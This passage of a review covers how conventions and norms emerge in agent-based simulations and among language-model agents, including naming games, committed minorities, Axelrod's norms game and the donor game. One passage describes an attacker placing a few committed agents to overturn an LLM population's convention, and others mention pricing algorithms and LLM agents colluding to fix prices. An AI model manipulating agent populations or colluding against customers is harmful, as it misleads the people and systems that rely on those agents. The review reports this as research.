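Agents that move can carry a convention from one neighbourhood to another. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) tests this in populations that already have a convention. A minority of "influencers" always use a new convention and sometimes swap places with a neighbour. The other agents, who move only in these swaps, adopt whichever convention they have seen more often among their neighbours over the current step and the last M steps.

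In this model, memory makes agents slower to abandon the old convention. An agent with four neighbours and no memory switches as soon as three of them use the new one. If it also remembers the previous five steps, it has 24 observations and switches only when at least 13 show the new convention. It would then need three neighbours using the new convention in five of the six steps. In the simulations, longer memories raised the share of influencers needed to convert half the population, but each further increase in memory had less effect.

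Movement had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Without it, influencers had to make up 28 to 40% of the population, depending on the network. When they moved in 10 or 25% of steps, the required share was 8 to 19%. This is a fall of about 40 to 80%, although Shymanski and colleagues describe a tenfold fall from about 25%. These figures come from runs of only 200 steps, and longer runs needed fewer influencers. Movement also changed the effect of extra links. When influencers moved, denser networks generally required more of them, since each agent had more neighbours for influencers to outweigh.

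Shymanski and colleagues conclude that, given enough time, the new convention nearly always takes over. This depends heavily on their model, in which influencers never abandon the new convention and nobody is equally committed to the old one, so nothing can reverse the change once everyone has switched. Without movement, a few scattered influencers may never convert anyone, because they are never a majority of the agents that anyone sees. The results are therefore better evidence that movement speeds up change than that change is inevitable.

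### How many agents make a convention

The share of agents that researchers require before they declare a convention ranges from 35 to 100%, according to Morris-Martin and colleagues, with 90% the most common. One study required only that a norm have more followers than any rival. The choice matters a great deal in practice. If a share q of the agents follow the main convention, the rest follow one other, and pairs meet at random, then 2q(1 − q) of encounters are mismatches:

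| Agents following the main convention | Encounters with a mismatch |
|---|---|
| 51% | 50% |
| 85% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

At the usual threshold, nearly one encounter in five still goes wrong. This may be acceptable for widgets, but not for which side of the road to drive on. A threshold of 35% makes little sense when there are only two options, because both can pass it at once. Success rates from different experiments are also hard to compare because the thresholds vary. Even Shoham and Tennenholtz required 95% in some tests and 85% in others.

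Villatoro and colleagues required 100% agreement because they had seen populations switch to the other convention after 90% of the agents had agreed. A quarter of their agents' choices were random, so the 100% presumably refers to the action each agent prefers. But full agreement is a demanding test for a large network, where one isolated pair can prevent it. The test also doesn't distinguish a population split 99 to 1 from one split evenly.

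Reaching a threshold share of the population does not show whether a convention will last. Morris-Martin and colleagues found that few studies specify how long that share must persist, and that most count a norm as having emerged as soon as the population reaches it. For a designer who wants to prevent conflicts, the share of encounters that end in conflict over a long period would be a more useful measure.

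## Conventions among language-model agents

HCR agents and reinforcement learners start with no knowledge of the game and learn from their encounters. A language model, a program trained to continue text, has already been trained on descriptions of conventions and coordination games, and probably on some of the experiments on them. If a population of language models agrees on something, the agreement may come from their encounters or from a preference they all started with. Since 2025, researchers have tried to distinguish these two causes, mainly with a task called the naming game.

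### The naming game

In the naming game, agents try to settle on a shared name for an object. Steels studied it in 1995, and Baronchelli and colleagues published a minimal version in 2006. Each agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at first. At each step, two agents meet at random, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer:

1. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
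2. If the hearer's list contains that name, both agents delete all their other names.
3. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the name.

Suppose A's list contains only F and B's contains only J. After A speaks to B, B has both names. If B then speaks to C, whose list contains only F, B is equally likely to say F or J. If B says F, both agents keep only F. If B says J, C adds J to its list. The number of names in circulation rises at first and then falls until one is left. The rules treat all names alike, so each has the same chance of being the one left.

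### Twenty-four copies of one model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced these simple agents with language models. Each population had 24 copies of a single model: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2023 or 2024. When two agents met, both picked one of ten letters at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt contained these payoffs, the agent's last five encounters, its score over them and an instruction to maximise its points, but did not mention a population. Each agent saw the letters in a new random order every time.

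Two agents that pick at random match a tenth of the time, so each loses 35 points per encounter on average (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). An agent breaks even when it matches one partner in three.

Populations of all four models came to use a single letter, within 15 population rounds for every model except Llama 2, which took longer. If a round has as many encounters as there are agents, as in the group's later papers, 15 rounds is 360 encounters, or 30 per agent. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

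### A bias that first choices don't reveal

Some letters won much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, Llama 3 populations settled on A, which is unsurprising because a single agent with an empty memory already preferred A. The more interesting results come from games with only two letters, Q and M, where single agents showed no clear preference:

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended on M |
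|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence is strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

To find the cause, they gave Llama 3.1 different histories and recorded how often it chose M next:

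| What the agent remembers | Probability of choosing M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 |
| It said Q, its partner said M | 0.951 |
| It said M, its partner said Q | 0.005 |
| A match on Q, then it said Q and its partner said M | 0.936 |
| A match on M, then it said M and its partner said Q | 0.159 |

After a mismatch, an agent nearly always takes its partner's letter. If both agents do this, they swap letters and the number using M stays the same. An asymmetry between the letters appears when agents remember two encounters. After a mismatch, an agent that has had one match on Q gives up Q 93.6% of the time, while an agent that has had one match on M gives up M only 84.1% of the time. When one agent of each kind meet, the expected number choosing M next time is 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095, an average gain of about 0.1 agents per meeting. Over many encounters, such gains can lead the whole population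 to use M.

A single agent therefore shows no bias in its first choice, but a researcher can reveal the bias using one copy of the model by supplying the right history. Training the model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause the bias, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training also became biased by its second encounter.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A committed minority, like Shymanski and colleagues' influencers, always uses an alternative convention. If the minority exceeds a certain size, called the critical mass or tipping point, the rest of the population switches to that convention. In a 2018 experiment with people, Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of about 25%.

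Ashery and colleagues began with populations in which every agent remembered only matches on one of the two letters, and then added agents committed to the other:

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

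Only Claude's threshold came close to the human figure. For Llama 2, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the population to overturn M. For all three Llama models, the letter that usually won was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q even without committed agents, although Q had worked in every encounter they remembered. These thresholds come from three runs for Llama 3 and ten for the others, and they apply only to this pair of letters.

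### Are the models repeating what they have read?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the models may simply be reproducing known results from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. A better test would use a game that the model has definitely never seen.

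They also object that the simulation code prunes an agent's options after a match, as in the minimal game, which would make later matches more likely whatever the model does. The researchers reply that pruning is a standard part of the naming game, and that it doesn't explain how pairs that have settled on different names reach a common one. Later simulations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) answer the objection better, because the agents still agree with no pruning rule, only a memory of five encounters.

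In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) address the objection about training data. They asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. GPT-4.1 had told Barrie and Törnberg that rational players would "lock in" to the first choice that worked. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that if agents did that, different pairs would lock in to different names and the population would never agree. They also argue that a memorised outcome can't explain why committed minorities succeed, why Llama 3.1 abandons Q, or why different models favour different letters.

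Barrie and Törnberg show that the models recognise this type of game, but not that recognition produces the agreement. Knowing that players usually converge doesn't tell an agent whether to say Q or M. The reply shows that the agents aren't following a fixed script, but they could still be using knowledge from training more flexibly, since a player who understood the game perfectly would also change names after meeting several partners who used a different one. Llama 3.1's move from Q to M is stronger evidence, because no standard account of coordination gives a player a reason to drop a name that has always worked.

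The dispute is a serious problem for researchers who use simulations to learn about people, because the agents' training data may include the results of human studies. The source of the agents' behavior matters less to a designer who wants to predict what language-model agents will do, although behavior from a familiar game may not carry over to an unfamiliar task.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

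Flint and colleagues studied how the outcome depends on the number of agents. Running thousands of language models at once would be too expensive, so they simulated the agents instead. In a game with two words, an encounter has four possible results, so there are 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. They gave a model each memory once, recorded the probability of each word, and had the simulated agents choose words with those probabilities. In their checks, the simulations closely matched populations of real models.

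The experiments used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words prone to stereotyping, such as "her" and "his". In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents had, or create one where they had none. Single Llama 3.1 agents, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The larger the population, the more often it settled on one particular word. Above a threshold size, every population that agreed chose that word. The threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". A few populations never agreed, including large Llama 3.1 populations choosing between "old" and "young".

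Small groups vary because early luck matters. If 24 agents each make an even first choice, the share that picks a given word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a point. A slight but systematic pull towards one word can lose to luck in the small group, but hardly ever in the large one. For a very large population, Flint and colleagues leave chance out altogether and describe the change over time with

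dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term represents agents that leave memory k, and the sum represents those that enter it. The equation has no random element, so a population that starts with empty memories always ends in the same state. In some cases, a population that already used the other word would keep it, but one that starts with empty memories never settles on it.

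### Agreement from the first encounter

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) reports a naming game with 24 agents and ten names, run on twelve small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Mistral and Llama 3.1. A convention counted as formed when the two agents' names matched in 95% of the last 50 encounters. With ten of the twelve models, the agents formed a convention in most runs.

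Six did so after 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the rule could detect a convention. Bin Tareaf had kept the full records for five of these, and in all five, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 encounters. By chance, one encounter in ten would match. The minimal naming game took a median of 2,076 encounters to reach agreement in the same setting.

Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program substituted the first name whenever it couldn't read a reply. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Agreement now took 75 to 129 encounters in the same five models, and it was slower in seven of the eight models tested. One of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs. The agents still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference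 for the name itself as well as for its position. Only a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 settled on a different name, and it agreed as quickly as before.

This is a good reason to distrust instant agreement, but it doesn't undermine the results of Ashery and colleagues, because they shuffled the letters from the start. The benchmark also gives little support for using such populations to predict human tipping points. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass, two tipped at 20% and five at 30% or more, all outside the human range of 21 to 25%.

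### Who meets whom

In all of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks, using the probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from the four models.

GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ agents took up to twelve times as long to agree on networks with fewer links, while Llama 3.1 showed no consistent pattern. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had only four neighbours.

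Fixed neighbours could also help agents agree. Large Llama 3.1 populations never agreed on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet, but they always agreed when each agent had four neighbours. This stopped working when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every encounter, so the agents needed to meet the same neighbours repeatedly.

The position of committed agents mattered even more. The table shows the median share needed to overturn a convention among 10,000 agents, on a network with hubs and on a more even one:

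| Position of the committed agents | Network with hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who controls 260 well-placed agents out of 10,000 could therefore overturn a typical convention on the first network. When the attacker's agents are placed randomly, tests in which any two agents can meet often overstate how secure a convention is. For Phi-4, overturning the favoured word took a median of 28.8% of agents in such a test, but only 12.8% when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the share rose instead, from 23.7% to 30.7%, so a designer would have to test the particular model and network.

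### When agreement is a norm

The emergence sense of "norm", a behaviour that most agents share, doesn't separate a convention that agents have worked out together from a preference they all had beforehand. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for this in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (November 2026):

- **Regularity:** does behaviour become less varied across the population?
- **Social maintenance:** does the regularity disappear if agents can no longer affect anything that matters to one another? Animals that all drink at the only water hole fail this test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. A regularity also passes if the same community maintained it in the past.
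- **Multiple equilibria:** do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different behaviours? Trading firms that compete to be fastest fail, because their rivalry pushes every market towards the highest possible speed.

Anagnou and Salge use "social scaffolding" for a regularity that passes the first two tests and fails the third. They conclude that the ten-letter game of Ashery and colleagues produced a norm, though a weak case of one because some letters were strongly favoured, and that populations above Flint and colleagues' threshold did not. The same tests can be applied to the other results:

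| Result | Behaviour becomes less varied | Agents maintain it | Runs end differently | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten letters, 24 agents | Yes | Yes, through the points | Yes | Norm |
| Q or M, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Yes, through the points | Yes, 26 to 14 | Norm |
| Q or M, Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Yes, through the points | No, M in all 40 | Social scaffolding |
| Two words, above the threshold size | Yes | Yes, through the points | No | Social scaffolding |
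| Fixed list, five small models | No, uniform from the start | No | No | Shared bias |
| Shuffled list, same models | Yes | Probably | No | Social scaffolding |

The fixed list is the clearest case of shared bias, because the agents' choices matched before any agent could have influenced another. With shuffled lists, interaction helped the agents agree but didn't determine which name won. In the largest populations, GPT-4o's "she" and "he" win on different networks, but each network always gives the same result, so they don't count as multiple equilibria.

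Several of the entries under social maintenance are judgements based on the game's design, since these experiments didn't remove the agents' influence on one another. A researcher could test them by replacing each partner's reply with a random letter and checking whether the population still converges. One reason to doubt these judgements is Bin Tareaf's report that rewarding mismatches did not reverse convention formation, which suggests that something other than the points may have kept those small models in agreement. Even where the points do matter, the experimenter supplied them, so the results don't show what norms language models would form without a score.

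The third test also depends on the number of runs. If Q had a 7% chance of winning each run, about one in 18 sets of 40 runs would still end entirely on M. A more basic objection is that the test measures arbitrariness, which is typical of conventions but not of every norm. Suppose the agents on the shared network link fined one another enough to make restraint the best choice. Every run would end in restraint, so the result would fail the third test, although most people would call it a norm.

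A designer who only wants to avoid mismatches might accept a shared bias, which works from the first encounter. But each population in these experiments consisted of copies of a single model, and none of the models dates from 2026. In an open system, agents may run on different models with different biases. In groups of 24, Phi-4 and QwQ tended to settle on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended towards "his". In a mixed population, these agents would start with opposite biases and would have to work out a convention.

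## Norms that are costly to follow: punishment and persuasion

Language models with opposite biases still have a reason to agree on a word, because both score points when they match. Rewards for matching can't support a norm that requires sacrifice, such as restraint on the shared network link. If no authority fines violators, the agents must do it themselves, and each would rather leave that to the others.

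### Punishing only the violators

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with a simulation called the norms game. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt it and set out its rules in full. Each of 20 agents in turn gets a chance to break a norm. It knows the probability S that any given agent will see it do so, which is a random number between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

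| Event | Agent that acts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the norm | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| Punishing a violator | −2 | −9 for the violator |

A violation therefore lowers the group's total score by 16 points even if nobody punishes it. An agent breaks the norm if its "boldness" is greater than S. If it sees another agent break the norm, it punishes that agent with a probability equal to its "vengefulness". After four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those that scored well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations change some of the copies.

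Under this kind of selection, an agent spreads if it does better than the others. Suppose every agent has vengefulness V. A violator gains 3 and expects to lose 9 × 19 × S × V = 171SV. Each of the others loses 1 and spends 2SV on average on punishing. The violator's lead over them is

(3 − 171SV) − (−1 − 2SV) = 4 − 169SV

If everyone always punishes (V = 1), breaking the norm gives a net gain only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. But an agent that never punishes saves 2 points for each punishment it skips and gets the same protection, so vengefulness tends to decline. Once V is below 4/169, breaking the norm gives a net gain even when everyone sees it.

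Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations had three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm about upholding another norm. Psychologists also use the word for any informal rule about how to enforce norms, as in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. If an agent sees a violation and ignores it, each of the remaining 18 agents notices this, again with probability S. Those that punish the agent lose 2 and reduce its payoff by 9. An agent's vengefulness is the same for both kinds of punishment. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs.

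This success is fragile. Suppose that boldness is continuous, and that all the other agents always punish and have a boldness of 4/169. Agents are more likely to witness violations with a higher S, so the average S of a witnessed violation is two thirds of the maximum, or about 1.6%. An agent that ignores one avoids losing 2 points and expects a penalty of 18 × 9 × 0.016 ≈ 2.6, so punishing is only slightly better. If boldness falls below about 1.9%, the expected penalty is less than 2 and ignoring violations becomes the better choice.

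Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run. When hardly anyone breaks the norm, vengefulness makes no difference to payoffs, so it can drift downwards by chance. When violations resume, too few agents punish them. Changes to the model also altered the result:

| Change | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Punishing non-punishers costs 0.2 and takes 0.9, a tenth of the original values | Collapsed quickly |
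| Mutations are a tenth as common | Collapsed sooner and recovered less often |
| Agents reproduce by winning random two-agent contests | Collapsed quickly |
| Breaking the norm brings 10 points instead of 3 | Held in almost all runs |

With the smaller penalties, an agent that ignores a violation loses only about 0.26 points, much less than the 2 it saves. Galan and Izquierdo consider these penalties more realistic, since people may grumble at a latecomer but rarely at colleagues who fail to complain about the latecomer. The same calculation explains the surprising last result. A larger temptation raises the break-even point to 11/169, so agents witness more violations, and an agent that ignores one loses about 7 points. A norm that agents break regularly can therefore last longer than one they rarely break. This depends on one trait governing both kinds of punishment. If the traits were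 separate, agents could punish violators and leave the punishment of non-punishers to others.

Whether the long run matters depends on how fast agents copy each other. If they did so once a minute, the 100 generations of Axelrod's original runs would take less than two hours, and a million generations would take nearly two years. The long run could therefore matter in the decentralised computer systems for which Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) re-examined the model in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*.

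The agents' starting boldness can also decide the outcome. In a version on a random network, *The norm game* (2008) reports that final boldness was close to zero when initial boldness was below a threshold, and jumped when initial boldness was above it. But the jump appeared only if an agent that once declined to punish became fully bold from then on. This is a strong assumption, because someone who avoids confronting litterers will not necessarily start littering.

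### Norms that help nobody

The metanorm would protect a useless norm just as well. Suppose a norm bans an act that brings an agent 4 points and harms nobody. The violator's lead over the others is again 4 − 169SV, so the ban is exactly as stable as Axelrod's norm. But the group loses 4 points each time an agent obeys the ban, whereas obeying Axelrod's norm saves it 16.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* credits Boyd and Richerson (1992) with showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, so that different groups end up enforcing different customs. It also describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which benefits sellers at their customers' expense, and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars.

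A pointless norm may still have a side benefit. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied populations of 12 reinforcement learners. Eight at a time gathered berries in a simulated world. Each berry was worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the target.

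The experiment had three versions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate it, the other agents saw that agent change colour, and any agent that hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule".

Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because they had eaten many other berries before it took effect. With the taboo, punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect, and agents learned to avoid it. Groups with the taboo earned more than those without rules, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Adding the silly rule increased earnings further in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal periods of training, although the result for the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

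Köster and colleagues attribute this result to practice. Two taboos produce more violations early on, so agents learn sooner to recognise and punish a marked agent, a skill that works for any taboo. Better enforcement then teaches agents to avoid the poison. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. A separate test supports the explanation, because agents trained under both taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent when alone with it and better at avoiding a poisonous berry when alone with one.

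An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), acknowledges that the silly rule helped the group only in the middle of training and that the experimenters supplied the taboos. A designer could therefore drop the silly rule once agents have learned to enforce the useful one. A bigger limitation is that agents gained reward by punishing violators. The experiment therefore shows how agents learn to enforce a norm when they benefit from enforcing it, whereas Axelrod's agents lost payoff each time they punished.

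### Guilt instead of punishment

Agents don't need to punish each other if each penalises itself. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, tried this at a simulated junction. If two cars both go, they crash and get −6 each. If one goes and the other stops, the one that goes gets 5. A car that stops after waiting d time steps gets −d^1.1, with a minimum of −6. Stopping therefore gives −1 after one step, about −5.9 after five, and −6, the same as a crash, from six steps on.

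The cars learned by reinforcement which direction should go first, and passed their experience on to new arrivals travelling the same way. With equal traffic on both roads, north–south cars got priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in the rest. When one road had 30% more traffic, its cars got priority after about 25,000 steps. After the researchers reversed the traffic, the norm reversed within about 6,000 steps.

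Giving the busier road priority keeps average delays low but can leave a car on the other road waiting. Mashayekhi and colleagues therefore added a "guilt" term, which a car with priority subtracts from the value it assigns to going first:

guilt = 0.5 × max(other car's waiting cost − own waiting cost − 4, 0)

If the other car has waited five steps and this one hasn't waited at all, guilt is 0.5 × (5.9 − 4) ≈ 0.9. After enough such encounters, going first is worth less to this car than giving way, so it lets the other car through.

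With guilt, the number of cars that waited six steps, the longest wait, fell from 650 to 425. Mashayekhi and colleagues say this serves Rawls's maximin rule, but the worst position did not improve, because the longest wait was still six steps. They also calculate that total waiting fell by 425 steps, but they count only waits of four steps or more, which may leave out much of the extra waiting by cars that gave way.

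The method requires each car to know how long the other has waited, and the simulation assumes that cars report this honestly. All the simulated cars were also equally prone to guilt. In an open system, an owner could switch off their own car's guilt and still benefit from the guilt of others. Built-in guilt is therefore better suited to a fleet from one manufacturer than to a road shared by cars from many manufacturers.

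### Language models in the donor game

Agents can also punish by refusing to help, which, unlike a fine, takes nothing directly from the punisher. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop a norm of giving that relies on such refusals. In their donor game, 12 copies of one model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they form pairs, and one agent in each pair may give up some of its units so that its partner receives twice that amount. Everyone ends with 10 units if nobody gives, while the average is 30,720 if donors always give everything.

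Agents never meet the same partner twice, so a donor can't expect the agent it helps to return the favor. It can only hope that a reputation for generosity will persuade others to help it. Donors therefore see what the recipient last gave, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. This history helps them tell punishment from free riding, which they couldn't do from a single refusal. Suppose A gave nothing to B. If B had given nothing to C, A may have been punishing a free rider, but if B had been generous, A is probably a free rider itself.

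At the end of each generation, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations five times for each model, then repeated the experiment with an option to spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's:

| Model | Without the option to punish | With the option to punish | Encounters with punishment |
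|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation developed in three of five runs | Average resources rose | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable improvement | Average resources fell sharply | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Resources declined in all five runs | Little change | 1.65% |

In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave 50 to 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

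It is also doubtful that punishment itself helped the Claude agents. They punished in about 0.06% of encounters, or roughly four times in 7,200 across all five runs. The threat may have been enough, since the instructions warned agents that others might punish them. The improvement could also be partly luck, because results varied widely between runs. The evidence that reputation mattered is better. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation was weaker among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents.

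All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment does show that a language model's familiarity with human norms doesn't guarantee cooperation. Cooperation also isn't always welcome. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents representing rival firms might use it to fix prices.

Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, had GPT-4 agents play Axelrod's norms game and discuss it in groups. The prompts gave each agent scores out of seven for boldness and vengefulness. Agents punished most often in groups with high scores for both, and rarely when either was low. This is unsurprising, because punishment requires a violator and a willing punisher, and the prompts supplied both. More interestingly, a principle resembling a metanorm emerged from the discussions, although GPT-4's training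 data may have included Axelrod's work.

### Norms spread in words

An agent that is fined learns that its behaviour is penalised, but not necessarily which rule it broke. *Punish and Voice* studied people in a public-goods game, where each player decides whether to contribute to a common fund. It compared punishment alone, a message alone, and a "sanction" that combined them, and found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a statement of the norm. The study also simulated agents that were more willing to contribute when the norm was more salient, to test whether this mechanism could explain how people behaved.

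Agents built on language models can also try to persuade each other without any fines. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, designed a system called CRSEC for this purpose:

1. A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, write norms that fit their own character descriptions. They rate each norm's importance from 1 to 100 and label it as injunctive ("no smoking indoors") or descriptive (people here shake hands when they meet).
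2. An agent that sees others acting against its norms may start a conversation about it. Other agents pick up norms from conversations and from what they observe.
3. Before accepting a norm, an agent checks that it matches the conversation or thought it came from, has the right label, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm the agent already holds.
4. The agent takes its accepted norms into account when it plans and acts.

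Ren and colleagues tested the system in Smallville, a simulated town of language-model agents. In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some norms, and social conflicts almost vanished. One habitual smoker gradually accepted "no smoking indoors" and later reminded another agent of it. Descriptive norms were harder to establish than injunctive ones.

The third step gives an advantage to whichever norm arrives first, since an agent rejects any norm that contradicts one it already holds. Two entrepreneurs with opposite norms could therefore split a town into two groups that hold opposite norms. Agents also merge their norms into fewer, more abstract ones from time to time. Ren and colleagues justify this as a way to protect agents' liberty, but as with SIMON's traffic norms, a merged norm can forbid more than the norms it replaces. For example, "do nothing indoors that might annoy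 others" forbids much more than "no smoking indoors" and "no loud music indoors".

An agent can state a norm, or even accept it, without acting on it. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, for example, one Claude agent's strategy was to give more in the last 14% of rounds, but agents never knew how many rounds were left, so this part of the strategy had no effect. The Gemini strategies quoted in the paper don't specify amounts, so it is hard to check whether the agents followed them. The number of agents that profess a norm is therefore a poor measure of how far it has spread.

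Ren and colleagues examined agents' actions as well as their words, but CRSEC is designed to make the two match, because its fourth step reminds agents of their norms before they act. *In Search of Machine Normativity* makes a related criticism of systems that build norms into language-model agents, including a 2025 design by Salmani and Lewis in which a second model checks an agent's responses against social expectations. It argues that such work studies the norms designers put in, rather than those the models would produce themselves. This matters less to a designer who only wants agents to adopt a new norm, but that designer would still need to know whether the agents keep the norm when it is costly. The Smallville smoker gave up only a preference stated in its character description. A harder test would pay the smoker for every cigarette it smoked indoors and measure how large the payment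 had to be before it broke the norm.

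## Inferring a society's norms by observation

Agents in Smallville could learn a norm because somebody stated it, but a newcomer to an open system may have to infer the norms from what others do, without anyone labelling that behaviour as good or bad. This task is called norm identification. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) lists several reasons why a newcomer may not be able to rely on being told the norms: bandwidth may be limited, the norms may be unwritten, the agents may share no vocabulary for them, some agents may lie, and the norms may change.

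Inferring norms is also useful to designers. *Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) describes three steps for steering a society: identifying a possible norm, judging whether it is beneficial, and then encouraging or discouraging it.

### Mining the events before a punishment

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, start from sanctions. Their agent enters a park without knowing its rules, but it can recognise a shout or a shake of the head as disapproval. It keeps a log like this one:

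| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A eats |
| 2 | A litters |
| 3 | B moves |
| 4 | A moves |
| 5 | B sanctions A |

The agent then looks for a prohibition in four steps:

1. It records what the agents around it do, as far back as its memory allows.
2. For each sanction, it extracts the last few events that came before.
3. It searches these extracts for actions, or sequences of actions, that often precede a sanction. These are its candidate norms.
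4. It asks a nearby agent whether a candidate really is a norm, and adopts it if the answer is yes.

The log above leaves three suspects: eating, littering and moving. If B later shouts at C, who littered and moved but didn't eat, eating becomes a less likely reason. Moving is harder to rule out because everyone does it. An earlier version of the method, from Lazzarin's master's thesis *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, therefore discards any event that is common across the whole log. But in a park where most visitors litter, it would discard littering too.

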